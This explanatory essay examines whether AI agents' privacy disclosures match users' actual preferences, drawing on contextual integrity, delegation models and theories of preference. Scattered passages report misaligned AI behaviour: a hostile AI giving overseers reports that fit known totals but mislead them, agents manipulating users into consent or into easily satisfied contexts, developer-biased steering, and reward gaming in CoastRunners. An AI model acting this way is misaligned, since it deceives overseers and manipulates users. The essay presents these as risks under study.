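# Aligning AI agents' decisions with users' actual preferences: the case of privacy

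## What an agent decides for its user, and why privacy is part of it

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, calendars and web pages. Whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to read, an agent can send a message, fill in a form or pay for goods. In doing so, it makes many small decisions that the user never sees. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, study how closely those decisions match the ones the user would have made.

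*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) argues that users can trust their agents only if the agents' decisions match what the users actually want. It treats privacy as a case of this because an agent must decide what to share, with whom and under which conditions every time it sends a message, writes a post or calls a tool.

### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats until it has finished or needs something from the user. It works with a harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), a set of tools, and an environment that determines which files, websites and systems it can reach.

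Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday near the theatre. The agent begins with a tool call, a structured request that the model writes to have other software do something and return the result. This call retrieves the calendar entry with the time of the play. The agent then searches for restaurants, finds one with a free table at six and opens its booking page. Some of what it needs comes from memory, a store of facts from earlier sessions, such as the user's mobile number and the shellfish allergy of the friend who is coming. The booking form has a field for a phone number. When the agent submits the form, it takes an outbound action, one that sends information from the user's own accounts to somebody else.

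By that point, the model is working from text that includes the whole calendar entry and every memory it has retrieved. Most of this has nothing to do with dinner, but any of it could end up in the form. The user gave the agent permission to read these things, but that does not settle what the agent may pass on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may be fine in a delivery order but out of place in a product-support request.

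Older software raised less of this problem because a programmer had made these decisions in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which a language model follows paths a programmer has coded, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. In a workflow for restaurant bookings, a programmer would already have decided which field of the customer record goes into which box on the form. An agent works that out during the task, and nobody can list beforehand which documents it will open.

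### What the instruction leaves open

The request for a table did not mention phone numbers. That is normal, and products of this kind have to cope with it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed products, counted a system as an agent only if it could handle under-specified instructions. It also had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance, and to have the access it needed to change things on a computer. (They add that words like "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and imply no human-like intention.)

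Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use the restaurant's request for a phone number as their opening example. In their set-up the agent can allow the disclosure, deny it, or escalate, which means passing the decision back to the user. Spelled out, the agent in the theatre example has to settle at least the following:

- whether to give a number at all, or look for a restaurant that takes bookings by email;
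- which number to give, since the user has a mobile and a work line, and the friend's number is in the contacts too;
- for what purpose, because the form may have a box that also permits offers by text message;
- whether to ask the user before doing any of this.

Suppose two users typed exactly the same request. Marta gives her mobile number to every restaurant because she wants a call if something goes wrong with the table, and she would find it tiresome if the agent stopped to ask. After years of marketing texts, Idris refuses to give his number whenever he can, and he would rather eat somewhere else than hand it over. An agent that fills in the mobile number and submits the form has served Marta well and Idris badly. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) calls a result task-valid if it satisfies the constraints in the instruction, and user-valid if it also fits the context, knowledge and preferences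 that the user never mentioned. Both bookings are task-valid, but only Marta's is user-valid.

Idris could have improved this instruction by adding one sentence. But to write an instruction that always works, he would have to foresee every form, and economists and legal scholars have long known that people cannot foresee every contingency, even with a lawyer's help. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the specifications people give to AI agents with contracts between people, which also usually leave some contingencies out, perhaps necessarily.

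Some evidence suggests that agents handle the gaps poorly. For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios in which a simple-looking request has an unstated requirement, such as a privacy boundary or an accessibility need, that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of the 16 models they tested passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Language models simulated the surroundings, and the paper dates from February, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest systems. But *AM-Bench* (2026), which appeared in October, still found that agents complied less well when the instruction left constraints unclear, and that they seldom asked for clarification. It advises users to name the data an agent may open and the changes that need approval before handing over the task, but it did not test whether this works.

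### What one user wants and what people accept

"What the user wants" can mean different things. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a prompt, a setting or a survey answer. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. An informed preference is what a person would want if they understood the consequences.

What a user says, what he does and what he would choose if he knew more can all differ. Idris may have written "keep my details private" in his settings and then, in a hurry, given his number to three restaurants last month. If he had known that one of them would pass it to an advertiser, he might have refused only that one. People disagree about which of these preferences an agent should follow. The user may also not have a definite preference yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, allows for preferences that users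 do not know they have until something in the interaction brings them out. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and models the agent's questions, examples and explanations as helping to form the preference.

A privacy norm is a shared expectation about which disclosures are acceptable in a given setting, while an individual privacy preference is what one particular user wants shared or withheld. Flemings and colleagues take the norm in the restaurant case to be clear: people generally accept giving a phone number for a reservation. Idris understands the norm and may well agree that restaurants can reasonably ask, but he does not want to give them his number.

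The gap matters for the whole argument about trust, since an agent could learn the norm perfectly and still get Idris wrong every time.

### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Most research on privacy in agents starts from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what was wrong with public surveillance, which older theories of privacy handled badly because the people being watched were in public. She argued that the norms of the setting in which people share information still apply when it is passed on. A patient can tell a doctor about symptoms without any loss of privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer.

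*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so on this view privacy has little to do with secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its context, or at least does not violate them. Checking this requires describing the flow by five parameters and comparing it with the norms. If any parameter is missing, the description is ambiguous and people will interpret it differently.

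| Parameter | What it records | In the booking | A change that could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | What kind of information it is | A mobile number | A home address |
| Subject | Whom the information is about | The user | The friend who is coming |
| Sender | Who passes it on | The agent, acting for the user | A booking platform that kept the number |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The restaurant | An advertising company |
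| Transmission principle | The condition on which it passes | Only for contact about this booking | Free use for marketing |

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Nissenbaum's examples include consent, notice, confidence, reciprocity and legal requirement. Flemings and colleagues also put the purpose of the disclosure under this heading, as the table does. Nissenbaum now thinks the theory may need a separate parameter for use, since a company can obtain data properly and then use it for something else. The sender is also hard to specify. In *Position*, a critique of how machine-learning researchers apply the theory, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) point out that a sender needs a role in the context, such as patient or doctor, and that calling the sender "an agent" does not supply one. It is not obvious whether the norms for an agent are those for a secretary, for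 the user in person, or for some new role.

The five parameters also make it easy to see where norms and individual preferences diverge. Flemings and colleagues write a request as *R* = {*d*, *u*, *s*, *r*, *t*}, one letter per parameter in the order of the table. A judgment by general norms depends only on *R*, so Marta and Idris get the same answer, but a personalised judgment also depends on *D*, a record of the user's own past judgments, so their answers can differ.

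An agent that follows Idris's preference not to share his number usually does not violate contextual integrity, because the norm about restaurants permits customers to give a number but does not oblige them to. If the norm includes the customer's consent as a condition, an agent that shares the number over Idris's objection breaks the norm as well as ignoring his preference. The harder conflicts arise when the user wants to share more than the norm allows, particularly about somebody else. Marta may be happy for the agent to put her friend's number on the form in place of her own, but the friend has a say in that.

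Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize the research itself. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, and all nine used either legal rules or people's collected preferences as a stand-in for norms. They object that a norm may serve a collective good even if many individuals dislike it. For example, American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, which protects public health even though a patient may resent it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) raises the same worry about preferences that researchers gather from users. None of the nine works took the theory's last step, which is to ask whether a norm is legitimate given the interests it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. So when a study reports that an agent "follows privacy norms", it often means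 that the agent's decisions match what a sample of people found acceptable. What the sample found acceptable is worth knowing, but it is neither a norm in Nissenbaum's sense nor what Idris wants.

### Leaks and omissions

Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table, and the user's calendar says the dinner celebrates the end of their chemotherapy. If the agent mentions this in the special requests box, hoping for a nicer table, that is a leak, meaning a disclosure judged inappropriate in its setting. If the agent leaves the box empty and so doesn't tell the restaurant about a shellfish allergy, that is an omission, meaning a failure to share information the task needed. Both facts are about health, so a rule against sharing health information would prevent the leak but cause the omission.

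An agent has to avoid both leaking sensitive information and omitting relevant information, because either failure is trivial to avoid alone. An agent can prevent leaks by disclosing nothing, but then it can't book a table. It can prevent omissions by pasting the whole calendar entry into the booking form, which may expose private details. Tamber and colleagues therefore had people mark each agent response twice, once for leaks and once for omissions. An agent can often take a middle course. *Say Something Else* (2026) describes the agent's problem as judging how much information is sufficient for the purpose, and one strategy it reviews is generalisation, which means replacing a detail with something vaguer. For example, "One guest has a shellfish allergy" tells the kitchen what it needs to know without identifying the guest.

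The word "leak" is common in this research but doesn't fit well with the theory behind it. Nissenbaum denies that data leakage is in itself a privacy harm, and she rejects the idea that privacy means disclosing as little as possible. *The Claws in Plain Sight* counts a disclosure as a violation if it exceeds what the task requires, even when the recipient is appropriate. The two standards disagree when the extra information is harmless. If the agent adds that the guests are going to the theatre afterwards, it has disclosed more than the booking needs, though few people would call that inappropriate.

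### What different kinds of evidence can show

The claim that trust depends on matching preferences can be examined without data, for instance by asking whether people trust human assistants who sometimes overrule them. Whether agents can match preferences at all is an empirical question, which choice experiments address most directly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and also wrote a prompt for an agent that would later choose for them, so the study could compare instructing an agent in words with instructing it by example. However, lotteries are much tidier than disclosures, so the results may not carry over to privacy decisions.

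Researchers also use surveys to ask about disclosures themselves. Many of these surveys use vignettes, short scenarios whose details the researchers vary, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that such designs measure what a population judges appropriate. The results are good evidence of what most people accept but weaker evidence of what any one person would do. The closest evidence for a particular user comes from a prediction test, which measures the match rate, the share of the person's own choices that an agent reproduces. Even when the match rate is high, some of the choices the agent reproduces may be ones the person would take back if they knew more.

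Benchmarks give agents set tasks and score what they send. They can catch leaks and omissions in realistic messages, but outsiders or other models usually do the scoring, and the person whose data is at stake may be fictional. Simulated purchases can show whether an agent follows an instruction about personal data when using the data would help it complete the sale. Only agents in actual use involve real users with something to lose, but the records of that use are patchy. An incident report rarely includes the number of similar tasks that went well, and a user who clicked "always allow" may have wanted that or may just have been tired of being asked.

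## The argument that trust depends on matching preferences

For users to trust their agents, Tamber and colleagues write, the agents' decisions "must align with what they actually want". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent makes many decisions that its user does not see.
2. The user cannot check all of them without giving up the time the agent was supposed to save.
3. A user has good reason to trust decisions they do not see only if those decisions match what they want.
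4. So a user has good reason to trust an agent only if its unseen decisions match what the user wants.

The first premise follows from how agents work. The second is a matter of degree, since Idris could insist on approving every form, but he would then spend all day reading them. Checking is also difficult. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that when an agent sends an email, the user has to judge whether it should have sent one at all, as well as whether the text is right. Tamber and colleagues add that users may have no reliable control over which private details an agent's messages expose, so part of the burden shifts to the agent.

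Most of the dispute is about the third premise, under which a match is necessary for trust but may not be sufficient.

### Trust, reliance and good reasons

The sentence from Tamber and colleagues is more plausible as a claim about when trust is justified than as a prediction that people will refuse to trust agents that get their preferences wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a language model can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it is competent, so people may happily trust an agent that serves them badly.

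*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) gives the fullest account of that question. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues start from philosophers' distinction between trust, an attitude, and trustworthiness, a property of whoever is trusted. Either can exist without the other. They also separate trust from reliance. People rely on something, such as a train timetable, when they predict its behaviour from its record. Trust adds expectations about motives and commitments, which is why people can be betrayed by a friend but not by a timetable.

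Some philosophers conclude that trusting a machine is a category error. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives that could lead them to betray anyone, but they think the concept of trust still applies. People can trust a system indirectly by trusting those who built it, and these systems are too opaque and unpredictable for users to simply rely on them as they would on a timetable.

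On their account, trust in an assistant is justified when the assistant is competent and aligned, which they spell out in four conditions:

- the assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do;
- the assistant is aligned with the user's values and interests;
- the developer has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities;
- the developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that is aligned with the user.

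Idris's agent could fail him in any of these ways. It might know that he hates giving out his number and still overlook the restaurant's email address, which would be a failure of competence. Or it might work as designed, but be designed to favour restaurants that pay the developer. Manzini and colleagues give a similar example of a holiday-booking assistant that steers its user towards companies that have paid for access. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call such outside interests "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

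This account requires more than Tamber and colleagues do, because it also involves the developer. It also has a slightly different target, the user's "values and interests", which may differ from what the user wants. For example, a person may want a third drink even when it isn't in their interest.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish in a footnote between two senses in which trust can be justified. The agent may actually be trustworthy, or the user may have good evidence that it is. Actual trustworthiness matters in the end, but users can act only on their evidence. More evidence also reduces the need for trust. If a developer publishes test results that outsiders can check, and regulators can punish false claims, a user can have what some philosophers call confidence, which rests on external rules rather than beliefs about anyone's motives.

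### When delegation pays

How closely an agent must match the user's preferences depends on how much harm a mismatch does and how much effort delegating saves. Suppose that making a decision oneself takes time and attention worth *e*, that a mismatch does harm *L* on the same scale, and that the agent's match rate is *m*. Delegating then does (1 − *m*)*L* of harm per decision on average, so it is worthwhile when (1 − *m*)*L* < *e*, or equivalently *m* > 1 − *e*/*L*. With *L* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, the agent has to match more than 95% of the user's choices.

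Users decide whether to delegate based on what they believe the match rate is, but their losses depend on the actual rate. Someone who believes the rate is 97% delegates because they expect to lose 0.3 per decision, compared with 0.5 if they decide for themselves. If the rate is actually 85%, they lose 1.5 per decision by delegating.

The match rate an agent needs rises with the stakes. If a mismatch causes a loss of only 1, such as a shop's newsletter going to the wrong email address, a match rate just above 50% is enough. If the loss is 100, the agent needs more than 99.5%. An average match rate is therefore a poor guide when decisions differ in importance. Suppose 97 of 100 decisions are trivial (a mismatch causes a loss of 0.1) and three concern the user's health (a mismatch causes a loss of 100). An agent that gets every trivial decision right and all three health decisions wrong has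 a match rate of 97% and causes a loss of 300. An agent that gets 50 trivial decisions wrong and the rest right has a match rate of 50% and causes a loss of 5. If the user made all 100 decisions themselves, the loss would be 50.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) analyse a richer model, prompted by their experimental evidence that people overestimate how closely AI choices match human ones. In the model, a user faces a problem without knowing its details. The user can spend attention to learn them, act on a default, or delegate to an AI that knows the details but is biased. Losses grow with the square of the error.

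Improving an AI's alignment can leave a user worse off if they underestimate its bias. Suppose the default gives an average loss of 1 and the AI has a bias of 2.1, so that delegating gives a loss of 2.1² = 4.41. A user who perceives only half the bias expects to lose 1.05², or about 1.10, by delegating, so they stick with the default. If the developer then reduces the bias to 1.9, the user expects to lose only about 0.90. They now delegate whenever considering the choice themselves would mean a larger loss than that, but they actually lose 3.61. This could not happen to a user who judged the bias correctly, because they would not delegate until the AI was good enough.

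The same model covers people who assume that the AI shares their tastes. If the AI is tuned to the average user, people with moderately unusual tastes delegate too much because they underestimate how badly it suits them. People with very unusual tastes notice the mismatch and make the decision themselves. So if Idris is only somewhat more private than average, he may be at greater risk than someone who never gives out a phone number.

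### Can people rely on an agent without a match?

People often delegate to others whose values differ from their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. They prove that a user who is willing to hand over *any* decision must meet an extremely demanding condition. After learning what the agent believes and values, the user would have to agree with it about which of any two actions is better. Handing over one class of decisions is much less demanding, because the agent only has to do better, on average, than the user would alone.

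In one example, a woman can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she makes 2 on average. An adviser can first look into a second box, where he learns one value that hers does not contain. If he wanted exactly what she wants, delegating to him would bring her 2.33 on average. But his payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, and this distorts his choices enough to reduce her average to 1.92, so she should keep the decision. If their payoffs differed by only half a point, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned adviser, and she should delegate.

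This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. The adviser's values need not equal the woman's, but his decisions have to come close enough to the ones she would want. (Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties are ideally rational, which neither users nor language models are.)

Safeguards are a more serious problem for the premise, because they could make it reasonable to rely on an agent with a mediocre match rate. In the simple model above, most safeguards work by reducing *L*. If the user could undo four-fifths of all mismatches without any loss, the expected loss from a mismatch would fall from 10 to 2, and the required match rate would fall from 95% to 75%. A spending limit caps the loss on any one purchase, and liability rules may compensate the user afterwards. Audits instead check a sample of decisions, which gives the user a better estimate of *m* and a chance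 to stop using a bad agent.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies another kind of limit, restricting what an AI knows when one cannot tell whether it is aligned. In the paper's medical example, an AI reports which patients need a risky treatment, and a designer chooses which facts about patients to reveal to it. Suppose that only a quarter of patients need the treatment and that the one fact revealed separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. Then even a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. Revealing more raises both the possible benefit from an aligned AI and the possible harm from a misaligned one.

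Most of these safeguards work badly for privacy decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features of a task that determine how much care delegation needs, and classes drafting an external email as reversible but sending it as irreversible. Similarly, Idris can cancel a table but can't take back the phone number the restaurant now has. Purchases can be capped at £50, but there is no obvious unit for capping disclosures. An audit would reveal the leak only after it had happened. To compensate him, someone would have to trace the marketing texts back to that booking and put a price on them.

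Tomašev and colleagues also say that tasks requiring a lot of context expose more private information, and that tasks whose success depends on preference typically need a human to specify what counts as good. Deciding what to disclose is a task of both kinds.

Restricting access is the safeguard that carries over best to privacy. An agent that cannot open the user's medical records cannot copy a diagnosis from them into a booking form. But the same restriction may also hide the shellfish allergy, causing the agent to omit it. The agent also needs access to some information to be useful, so there will be disclosures that no safeguard covers. The third premise seems roughly right for those disclosures, but it is too strong for a refundable purchase under a spending limit.

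### Is a match enough?

If Marta's agent puts her friend's number on the form, as she wants, it matches her preference perfectly but gives the friend no reason to trust it. The problem is much worse if a user wants help finding a former partner's address. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that a user's values may harm the user or other people, and they leave open whose values an assistant should align with. The argument from preferences concerns only the user's own trust. Contextual integrity can fill part of this gap because its norms also protect the people the information is about.

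A match may also exist without anyone being able to verify it. If an agent reproduces 97% of Idris's choices but he has no evidence of this, he has no good reason to trust it, even though it is trustworthy. Checking an agent's reports against known totals may not help. In another of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, a designer knows that a treatment works for 40% of patients, and the AI learns a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The treatment would help everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A hostile AI reports that it would help nobody in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows, and the designer treats only the larger group, where nobody benefits.

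The same thing can happen with disclosures. Suppose Idris would give his number to four out of ten businesses. An agent that gives it to four looks right on a monthly summary, but it may have picked four that he would have refused, and so matched only two of his ten decisions. Showing a match therefore requires comparing individual decisions. Stocker and Lehr likewise argue that governing agents will require measurement systems that can detect misalignment. They also observe that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user comes to depend on it and the more exposed the user is if it stops.

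There is some evidence that people do not consider a match enough for trust. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One AI adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons the participant ranked lower. Another gave reasons that fitted the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. A third fitted the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

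When participants chose whom to ask for advice, the most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, gave reasons that fit their values but recommended a decision that did not. That preference weakened when participants considered the advisers for new tasks. People also rejected all the advisers more often as the adviser's control over the task increased, from 12% of choices when it would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from a questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so some of the "matching" advice may not have matched. Still, participants could always choose an adviser designed to match their values in both its reasons and its decision, and many declined it.

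They may have had a good reason. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) finds that people's views on delegation reflect how much they value taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. It suggests letting users delegate carrying out a task but choose the points at which the agent needs their approval. In the simple model, *e* is the burden of deciding for oneself. It may be negative for someone who enjoys choosing a friend's present, or who thinks telling people about an illness is their own business, and then even a perfect match rate would not make delegation worthwhile.

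### Privacy control as an alignment problem

If disclosures do need to match the user's preferences, permission settings look crude. Users usually make broad choices about data access in advance. In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the agent should instead learn what each user wants. Their position paper proposes a design but does not test it.

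The design combines contextual integrity with privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the benefits of a disclosure against its risks. The five parameters of contextual integrity describe the context, *C*. An action, *a*, consists of the data the agent would use and what it would do with them. Zhang and colleagues assume that each user has a reward function, which gives every action in every context a number that is positive if the benefit outweighs the privacy risk for that user and negative if not. The agent cannot observe this function, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible functions and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

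The agent learns through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goal, but the machine starts out unsure what that goal is. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent could make a better suggestion by searching the user's old conversations, so it explains this and asks permission. The user says no and asks for somewhere popular. The agent suggests popular romantic restaurants and lowers its estimate of how acceptable this user finds such searches. When the same user later wants a quick lunch, the agent neither searches the old conversations nor asks to. It goes back to asking when a situation is new, or when the stakes are high and it is unsure.

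A permission setting typically either lets an agent read the chat history or forbids it. A learned preference could also take into account the purpose and the recipient, so the agent could use the history to plan a work trip but not an anniversary. It could also cover requests that nobody foresaw when the user chose the settings, and it would spare users from configuring everything by hand, which Zhang and colleagues say users find exhausting.

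The proposal assumes that the user has a preference stable enough to learn, and that a reply is evidence of it. How strong the evidence is depends on why people refuse. Suppose the agent thinks the user is as likely to mind such searches as not. If people who mind refuse 90% of the time and people who don't mind refuse 20% of the time, one refusal raises the probability that this user minds to 82%. If people who don't mind refuse 60% of the time, because they are busy or find the question odd, the same refusal raises it only to 60%. The lunch example also goes further than the theory strictly allows, because Zhang and colleagues say that preferences depend on context, yet in the example a refusal about an anniversary determines what the agent does about lunch.

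The paper acknowledges several other difficulties. An agent rewarded for obtaining consent may learn to talk people into giving it. An agent's explanation can itself reveal private information, as when it justifies a request by mentioning the user's searches for diabetes products. Frequent questions wear people out until they accept everything. The record of a user's privacy preferences is also sensitive, so the agent has to collect private information to protect privacy. The paper therefore recommends keeping the learned model on the user's device. The framework also depends on the agent acting in the user's interest, which is partly up to the developer.

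An agent can only estimate what a user prefers, but the operating system enforces a permission whatever the agent has learned. If Idris blocks access to his contacts, the agent can't pass on a friend's number even if its model of him is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues would let the agent treat existing settings as evidence of what the user prefers. But where a mistake would do serious, permanent harm, it would be safer to keep the setting as a hard limit and let the agent use what it has learned only within that limit.

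## What counts as a user's actual preference

An agent could judge what Idris wants by his setting ("keep my details private"), by his three hurried bookings, or by what he would have done if he had known that one of the restaurants passes numbers to an advertiser. It would handle the next booking form differently in each case, and its developer could truthfully describe all three versions of the agent as aligned with his preferences.

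*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: the user's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

### From instructions to interests

An agent that follows instructions does what the user literally asks. Idris asked for a table for two on Friday near the theatre, so the agent may put anything in the booking form that secures one, including his phone number. If it also takes his privacy setting literally, it may refuse to give even his name, and then it can't book. Gabriel gives two examples of literalism. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

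Many researchers would therefore rather have an agent do what the user means. An agent that follows Idris's intentions would work out that he wants dinner before the play and no marketing texts afterwards, and it would look for a restaurant that takes bookings by email. But users don't have intentions about every choice an agent faces. Idris may have none about the box that permits offers by text, because he didn't know the form would have one. He may also have based an intention on a false belief, for example that restaurants delete phone numbers after the meal.

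Where intentions run out, an agent can look at what the user has done. This has practical advantages, since the agent has the data and can act on it without interrupting anybody. To get from choices to preferences, researchers usually assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality:

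*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of choice *c*, *U*(*c*) is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose Idris gave his number on three forms and left the box blank on a fourth. The odds are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in utility between giving and withholding is ln 3, or about 1.1. The agent concludes that he prefers giving his number, but it can't tell how strongly, because the difference in utility is 1.1 if β = 1 and 0.11 if β = 10. If the model allowed β = −1, meaning that he tends to pick what he likes less, the agent would conclude from the same four forms that he prefers to withhold it. Someone who would rather withhold his number but fills in every box because the form looks official will leave much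 the same record.

Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals preferences only about situations people have faced, which excludes most emergencies. He also doubts that revealed preferences deserve much authority, because people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their preferences to what they can get. Adaptation matters for privacy because a person who has only seen booking forms that require a phone number may stop objecting to giving one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

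An agent that follows informed preferences does what Idris would want if he were rational and knew the facts. It reads the three restaurants' privacy policies, gives his number to two of them and withholds it from the one that deals with the advertiser. This is probably the most natural reading of what a user "actually" wants. But the agent can't observe these preferences, so it has to estimate what Idris would choose if he knew things he doesn't, and somebody has to decide which facts count. A developer who earns a commission on bookings might decide that users who understood the convenience would share more. A well-informed user may also want to hurt someone.

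An agent could instead serve the user's interests, even when the user disagrees about what they are. It might give out Idris's number over his objection because it judges that losing the table would spoil his evening more than a few texts would. It might withhold Marta's number to protect her, and annoy her every time she books. Gabriel finds this approach attractive because people agree fairly widely about the core of well-being, such as health, security and autonomy. With phone numbers, though, autonomy is the main interest at stake, so an agent that overrides Idris for his own good damages one of the interests it is meant to serve. This approach also doesn't settle what the agent should do when two people's interests conflict, as they do when Marta offers her friend's number.

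That is one reason Gabriel settles on values, meaning principles about what an agent ought to do. Such principles can let the user decide within limits that protect other people. They would stop Marta's agent from handing over the friend's number, but no moral principle determines whether a restaurant may have Idris's number. Within those limits, his agent still needs to know what he wants.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

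Most of the candidates so far depend on Idris already having a preference for the agent to find. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In their best-known experiments, people who chose between two bets tended to pick the one with the better chance of winning. When they had to put a price on each bet, they often put the higher price on the one with the larger prize, and neither answer is obviously their real preference.

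Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, commensurates the results (puts them on one scale) and then decides. Idris might judge a booking form by how quick it is, how many texts it will lead to and whether leaving a box empty seems rude. If he can weigh these against each other, he forms a preference. If he can't, he has what philosophers call a preferential gap, in which he neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. A utility function can't represent this gap because it gives every option a number.

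A record of choices also leaves out the reasons for them, which affect what the person would do next time. Suppose a third user, Nadia, refuses to give restaurants her phone number because a former partner once traced her through a booking. Her record looks the same as that of a man who refuses because he hates marketing. If a restaurant promised in writing never to send marketing, the man would give his number, but Nadia would still refuse. An agent that had learned only which boxes they left empty would treat them alike and get one of them wrong.

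### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should not aim at its user's preferences at all. Preferences change, vary with context, are incomplete and are sometimes unacceptable, so an instruction to satisfy them often has no definite meaning. They also warn that rewarding an agent for satisfying whatever the user wants in each context gives it an incentive to steer the user into contexts where the user is easy to satisfy. An agent scored on how often Idris approves its disclosures might learn to suggest the kinds of booking where he approves everything.

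Their alternative is to align AI systems with standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, on which everyone affected could agree. They think matching preferences can still be appropriate in narrow decisions where people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries or planning travel. Booking a table looks like a decision of this kind, but the agent booking it may also be able to see the chemotherapy appointments in the user's calendar.

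Defenders of preferences can try to repair the view, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reviews several ways of doing so. Some welfare economists ignore choices made under conditions such as addiction. Other theorists "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias, or count people's preferences about their own preferences. The paper objects that every repair relies on a judgment from outside the theory, because a ranking of options doesn't show which choices are distorted. The objection seems right, but it may not matter much for a decision about a phone number. Giving Idris's hurried choices less weight than his considered ones is a modest judgment, and he can confirm or reject it himself.

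The role of a good assistant also depends on preferences. A good assistant would mostly handle Idris's number however Idris wants. A standard that everyone negotiates could forbid assistants to hand over other people's numbers without asking. But if it also settled what happens to the user's own number, Marta and Idris would get the same treatment, whatever each of them wanted. So the standard has to leave that decision to the individual, and the agent still has to find out what the individual wants.

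Other critics focus more on what can be learned from a user. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's account of values too vague to use, and defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. Under this definition, one can ask people for examples of choices they made according to their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods of training on preferences treat them as uniform and static. Recording users' preferences with reasons and dates would address much of both criticisms without giving up on preferences.

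### The privacy paradox

Privacy is a hard case for any of these targets because people's behavior seems to contradict what they say about it, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) rejects the name but reviews the evidence behind it. In one study, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose between two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper store even if it was the one asking for more sensitive information, and they showed no preference when the prices were equal.

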